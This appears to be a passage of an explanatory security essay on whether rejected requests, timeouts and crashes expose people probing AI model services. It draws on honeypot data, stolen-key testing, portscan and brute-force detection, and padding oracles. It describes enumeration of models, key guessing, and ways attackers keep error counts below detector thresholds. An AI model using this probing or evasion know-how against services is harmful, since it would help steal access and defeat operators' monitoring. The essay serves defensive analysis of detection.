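None of these requests needs to cause a failure. A model that answers "hi" is working normally, and so is a server that returns its catalogue, which is meant for software to read. The GreyNoise campaign averaged only about five sessions a minute, too few to slow down a busy service. An operator watching timeouts and crashes would have seen nothing unusual.

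The traffic does leave other clues, but each of them can have an innocent source.

| Clue | What the honeypots recorded | Who else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 80,469 sessions from two addresses | A busy application |
| Repetition | The same greeting 2,619 times to each model | A program that regularly checks whether a service is up |
| Source | Addresses with a history of attacks | An honest customer who now has the same address |
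| Breadth | Requests for more than 73 models | A company comparing models |

Requests to many different models are probably the most useful of these signs, since few customers need dozens of models from rival developers within a few days. GreyNoise recommends alerts for rapid requests to many models and for the exact questions its visitors asked. It also found the same software fingerprint, a pattern in how a program formats its requests, in 99% of the attacks in the smaller campaign. Those attacks came from 62 addresses in 27 countries, so the fingerprint linked visitors that would have seemed unrelated to an operator counting requests per address.

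Zenity Labs describes short, repeated greetings as "reconnaissance, not normal traffic". That is a reasonable assumption on a honeypot, which has no customers. But many honest users of a real chatbot start with "hi", and ordinary applications read the model catalogue to fill a menu. Researchers can't measure a false positive rate on a honeypot because it has almost no innocent visitors.

The honeypots also imitated servers that organisations run themselves, often without a password. They provide good evidence about people searching for open servers, but much weaker evidence about people testing the filters of a large commercial service, where every request needs an account.

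### Errors that a real server would have returned

The honeypots may make this probing seem to cause fewer errors than it would on real servers. GreyNoise and Zenity describe what visitors sent, but a real server might have rejected many of the same requests. An Ollama server normally has only the models its owner installed, so a visitor who asked for 73 models would mostly be asking for ones the server did not have. OpenAI tells developers to expect a "not found" error when they ask for something that does not exist.

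The address that sent "hello" to 31 models also tried 40 different keys, including a well-known default. A gateway that checks keys would have rejected every wrong one. Some services might also have rejected GreyNoise's 8,073 empty prompts as badly formed.

By contrast, whoever sent "Hi" to eight models from one address had apparently found out which models the server had. They could have sent the same 20,952 messages to a real server with those models and never received an error. Both visitors sent automated, repetitive requests, but only the key guesses would have stood out in an error log.

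An operator who counts only crashes and timeouts would still miss both visitors, because the system rejects a request with a wrong key without crashing or timing out. A rule like Elastic's could catch the visitor that guessed, if the rule covered wrong keys.

### Why people who guess get more errors

*Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) measured this difference in network traffic. It studied portscans, in which someone tries many network addresses in search of a computer to attack. Honest visitors nearly always knew which address they wanted, but a person guessing at random would usually reach nothing, because only about 4% of addresses at the larger of the two research laboratories studied had an active computer.

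Their detector keeps a score for each visitor. The score measures how much better the visitor's record fits a scanner than an honest user. They assumed that 20% of a scanner's connection attempts succeed, compared with 80% of an honest user's. Each unsuccessful attempt therefore multiplies the score by 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4, and each successful one divides it by 4:

score = 4^(unsuccessful attempts − successful attempts)

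To catch 99% of scanners with a false positive rate of 1%, the detector raises an alarm when the score reaches 0.99 ÷ 0.01, or 99. Three failed attempts in a row give a score of 64, and a fourth raises it to 256, so the detector can stop a scanner after four guesses. Repeated attempts to reach the same computer count only once.

At the larger laboratory, the detector caught all 122 scanners that an existing system had identified, taking four attempts on average. It wrongly flagged 33 of the 2,811 apparently honest visitors who had tried at least four addresses. Of these, 29 were proxies, which carry many people's traffic, or web crawlers, which follow broken links. AI agents may cause similar false alarms, since a harmless agent working from an outdated list of models will make wrong guesses.

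Jung and colleagues had to decide for themselves which of the remaining visitors were hostile, which weakens their results. They relied largely on the share of each visitor's connections that failed, which the detector also measures, and they admit that this argument is nearly circular. In a comparison with two older systems, the detector had a precision of 96%, but more than a fifth of the visitors in that test were hostile. Its precision would be much lower on a service where attackers are rare.

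The formula's main weakness is that every success cancels an earlier error. An attacker who already knows some working addresses can keep the score low, and Jung and colleagues concede that evading the detector is "not so difficult". A visitor can get this kind of knowledge from a public model catalogue in a single request.

Attackers can also divide the guesses among many addresses, so that each address causes only a few errors. Javed and Paxson (2013), in *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing*, looked for this in eight years of login records from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. They first removed the obvious attackers, which were computers that failed to log in to one server at least 20 times within an hour without succeeding. They then looked for changes in the laboratory's total number of failed logins, much as Denning had proposed in 1987.

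Researchers found dozens of coordinated attacks, including a few that succeeded. A detector that checked each computer separately would have missed all of them. In one campaign, which honeypots in Norway recorded in 2010, more than 5,500 computers made an average of four login attempts each, as many as an honest user who has forgotten a password could easily make.

These attackers still had to make wrong guesses, so they could hide their individual errors but not the total. The total helped reveal them partly because only about 116 people logged in by password on an average day. A large AI service has so many innocent errors that a few thousand more might not noticeably change the overall rate. Its operator would have a better chance of detecting an attack by tracking a single type of error that is normally rare.

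### When the error is the answer

Some attackers can't avoid causing errors because they learn from the errors they cause. *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (Vaudenay, 2002) describes a well-known example from cryptography. Some encryption methods work on blocks of a fixed size, so the sender fills the end of the last block with padding in a set pattern. The receiver decrypts the message and checks the pattern. An attacker who can submit altered messages and find out which ones pass this check learns a little about the hidden text each time. After enough attempts, the attacker can read the message without the key.

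Vaudenay calculated that the attack takes an average of about 1,000 queries per eight-byte block, and the receiver would reject most of them. An operator who counts errors by type would have a good chance of noticing the attack.

How the receiver reacts to an error matters more than the wording of the error message. In the version of TLS (the protocol that protects web traffic) that Vaudenay studied, a padding error ended the session, so an attacker could make only one wrong guess per session. A related protocol for mobile phones only sent a warning and continued the session, because phones of the time had little computing power for starting new ones. The attacker could therefore keep guessing, although some versions limited the number of errors per session.

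Removing the error message altogether may not help. The IPsec protocol discarded a badly padded message and logged the error without replying, but Vaudenay thought an attacker could still learn something from the lack of a reply.

His remedy was to have the receiver first check whether anyone has altered the message, and look at the padding only if nobody has. Every altered message then fails at the same point, whatever it contains, so the error is useless to an attacker. Mitchell's later study of such attacks, *Error Oracle Attacks on CBC Mode*, also recommends this combination of encryption and authentication wherever possible.

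An AI service can't adopt the remedy completely, because honest customers need to know whether a model is available to them. The intruders Sysdig described relied on getting that information when they tested stolen credentials with a request that would be rejected. They also needed far fewer errors than Vaudenay's attacker. An alarm that goes off after a hundred errors would catch an attack that requires a thousand, but it would miss one that requires a single error.

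*CAPEC-54*, an entry in MITRE's catalogue of attack methods, describes the general practice of causing errors to learn how an application works. It lists repeated errors from the same piece of code as a sign of the attack, but warns that spotting them takes careful monitoring. It also says the attacker has to experiment without affecting the logs so much that somebody responds.

### How much an error should reveal

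If error messages help attackers, an obvious response is to make them vaguer. On a login page, for example, a message that the password is wrong also confirms that the account exists, so someone with a long list of email addresses can find out which ones have accounts to attack. The *Authentication Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on web security, recommends showing the same message whether the password is wrong, the account is locked or the account doesn't exist.

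Even if a login page shows the same error message whether or not an account exists, an attacker may be able to tell the two cases apart. OWASP points out that the page can return a different HTTP code for each. It can also respond faster when there is no account, because it has no password to check.

Vague messages can also confuse honest users, and OWASP accepts that some may give up on the application. It suggests that the decision to use such messages should depend on how critical the application is. Burke, in *Invalid Username or Password*, argues that they bring most websites no benefit, because anyone can try to register with an email address and the sign-up page will often reveal whether it already has an account. Burke found that Amazon and several other sites did this. A WordPress developer likewise rejected a request to make the software's login errors less specific, explaining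 that security had to be balanced against ease of use.

*Top 25 Series Rank 16 Information Exposure Through an Error Message*, from the security training organisation SANS, argues that applications should tell users as little as possible. Its examples are mostly file locations, database passwords and signs of exploitable flaws. Few customers could use those details, so hiding them does them little harm. Deciding whether to reveal that an account or a model exists is harder, because honest people need that information too.

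OpenAI's error messages are more specific about badly formed requests than about unavailable models. For a badly formed request, OpenAI says the message should identify the faulty setting and what the service expected, which can save a programmer hours. In *The model gpt-4o-audio does not exist*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer was told that the model "does not exist or you do not have access to it". The developer was puzzled because an earlier email had seemed to promise the model until January 2027. Covering both possibilities in one message reveals less about unreleased or restricted models, but it left the developer unable to tell whether the name was wrong, the account lacked permission or the email was mistaken.

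Vague error messages can also make failures weaker evidence of an attack. A confused developer will probably try several variations, adding more innocent errors to the log. An attacker who learns nothing from an error can instead ask a harmless question and see whether the model answers, as the visitors GreyNoise observed did. If Bedrock had returned the same error for a bad setting and for missing access, the intruders Sysdig observed might have done this too, and their test would have appeared in the log as a success.

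One compromise is to give users less detail than staff. MITRE suggests a "code book", in which the user sees only a number and the helpdesk looks up what it means. MITRE's *CWE-209*, from a companion catalogue of software weaknesses, recommends keeping necessary detail in the logs, but leaving out passwords and considering who might read them. Open Security Architecture's *SI-11 Error Handling* reproduces a similar US government security control, under which error messages should help people correct a problem without revealing anything exploitable, and only certain people may see them.

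This works only if the internal record stays precise. DevelopSec, a podcast on software security, describes a system that logged the same value for a wrong password and for a failed second login step, such as entering a code sent to a phone. From the log, it looked as if intruders already had users' passwords and were stuck on the second step, when they were still guessing the passwords.

It seems sensible for an AI service to explain invalid settings to paying customers and to hide internal details from everyone. Neither measure stops someone with a stolen key, who gets the same explanations as the key's owner.

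### Who a failure signal would catch

Rejected requests are most likely to expose someone who knows little about the system and has not tried to hide. A script that works through a list of keys or model names will cause many errors, especially before it finds ones that work. Anyone whose method requires hundreds of errors is also exposed, as long as the operator counts the right type of error. Crashes and timeouts would expose fewer people. They could reveal an exploit that went wrong or an attempt to exhaust the service, but the visitors in the honeypot recordings did not need to cause crashes or timeouts.

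A patient attacker with a working key and the list of models may cause no more errors than an ordinary customer. Neither may someone who probes the filters with well-formed questions, since the system will log the results as blocks, refusals and successful answers rather than errors. Operators are more likely to find these people through account histories. Even a careless attacker may become harder to find over time, because each error they cause can help them avoid the next one.

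These conclusions rest on a few recordings and on comparisons with older systems. To test them, an AI company would need to publish the share of confirmed attackers whose accounts showed unusual errors beforehand, and no company seems to have done so. It would have to choose attackers it had found by means other than those errors, such as the content of their prompts or an outside tip. Otherwise it would repeat the circular argument that Jung and colleagues acknowledged.

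A study would also need to report the share of honest accounts of similar age and activity that had unusual errors. If 40% of attackers and 40% of new customers had them, the errors would not help tell the two groups apart. Separate figures for rejected requests, timeouts and crashes would show which should trigger an alarm, and the dates would show whether the errors came early enough for a defender to prevent harm.

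Data on confirmed attackers would still leave out the quietest ones, because it covers only those who got caught. A company could partly fill that gap with data from its own security testers, because it knows exactly which accounts they used and when. But testers have permission, so they may be less careful than criminals about the errors they leave behind.
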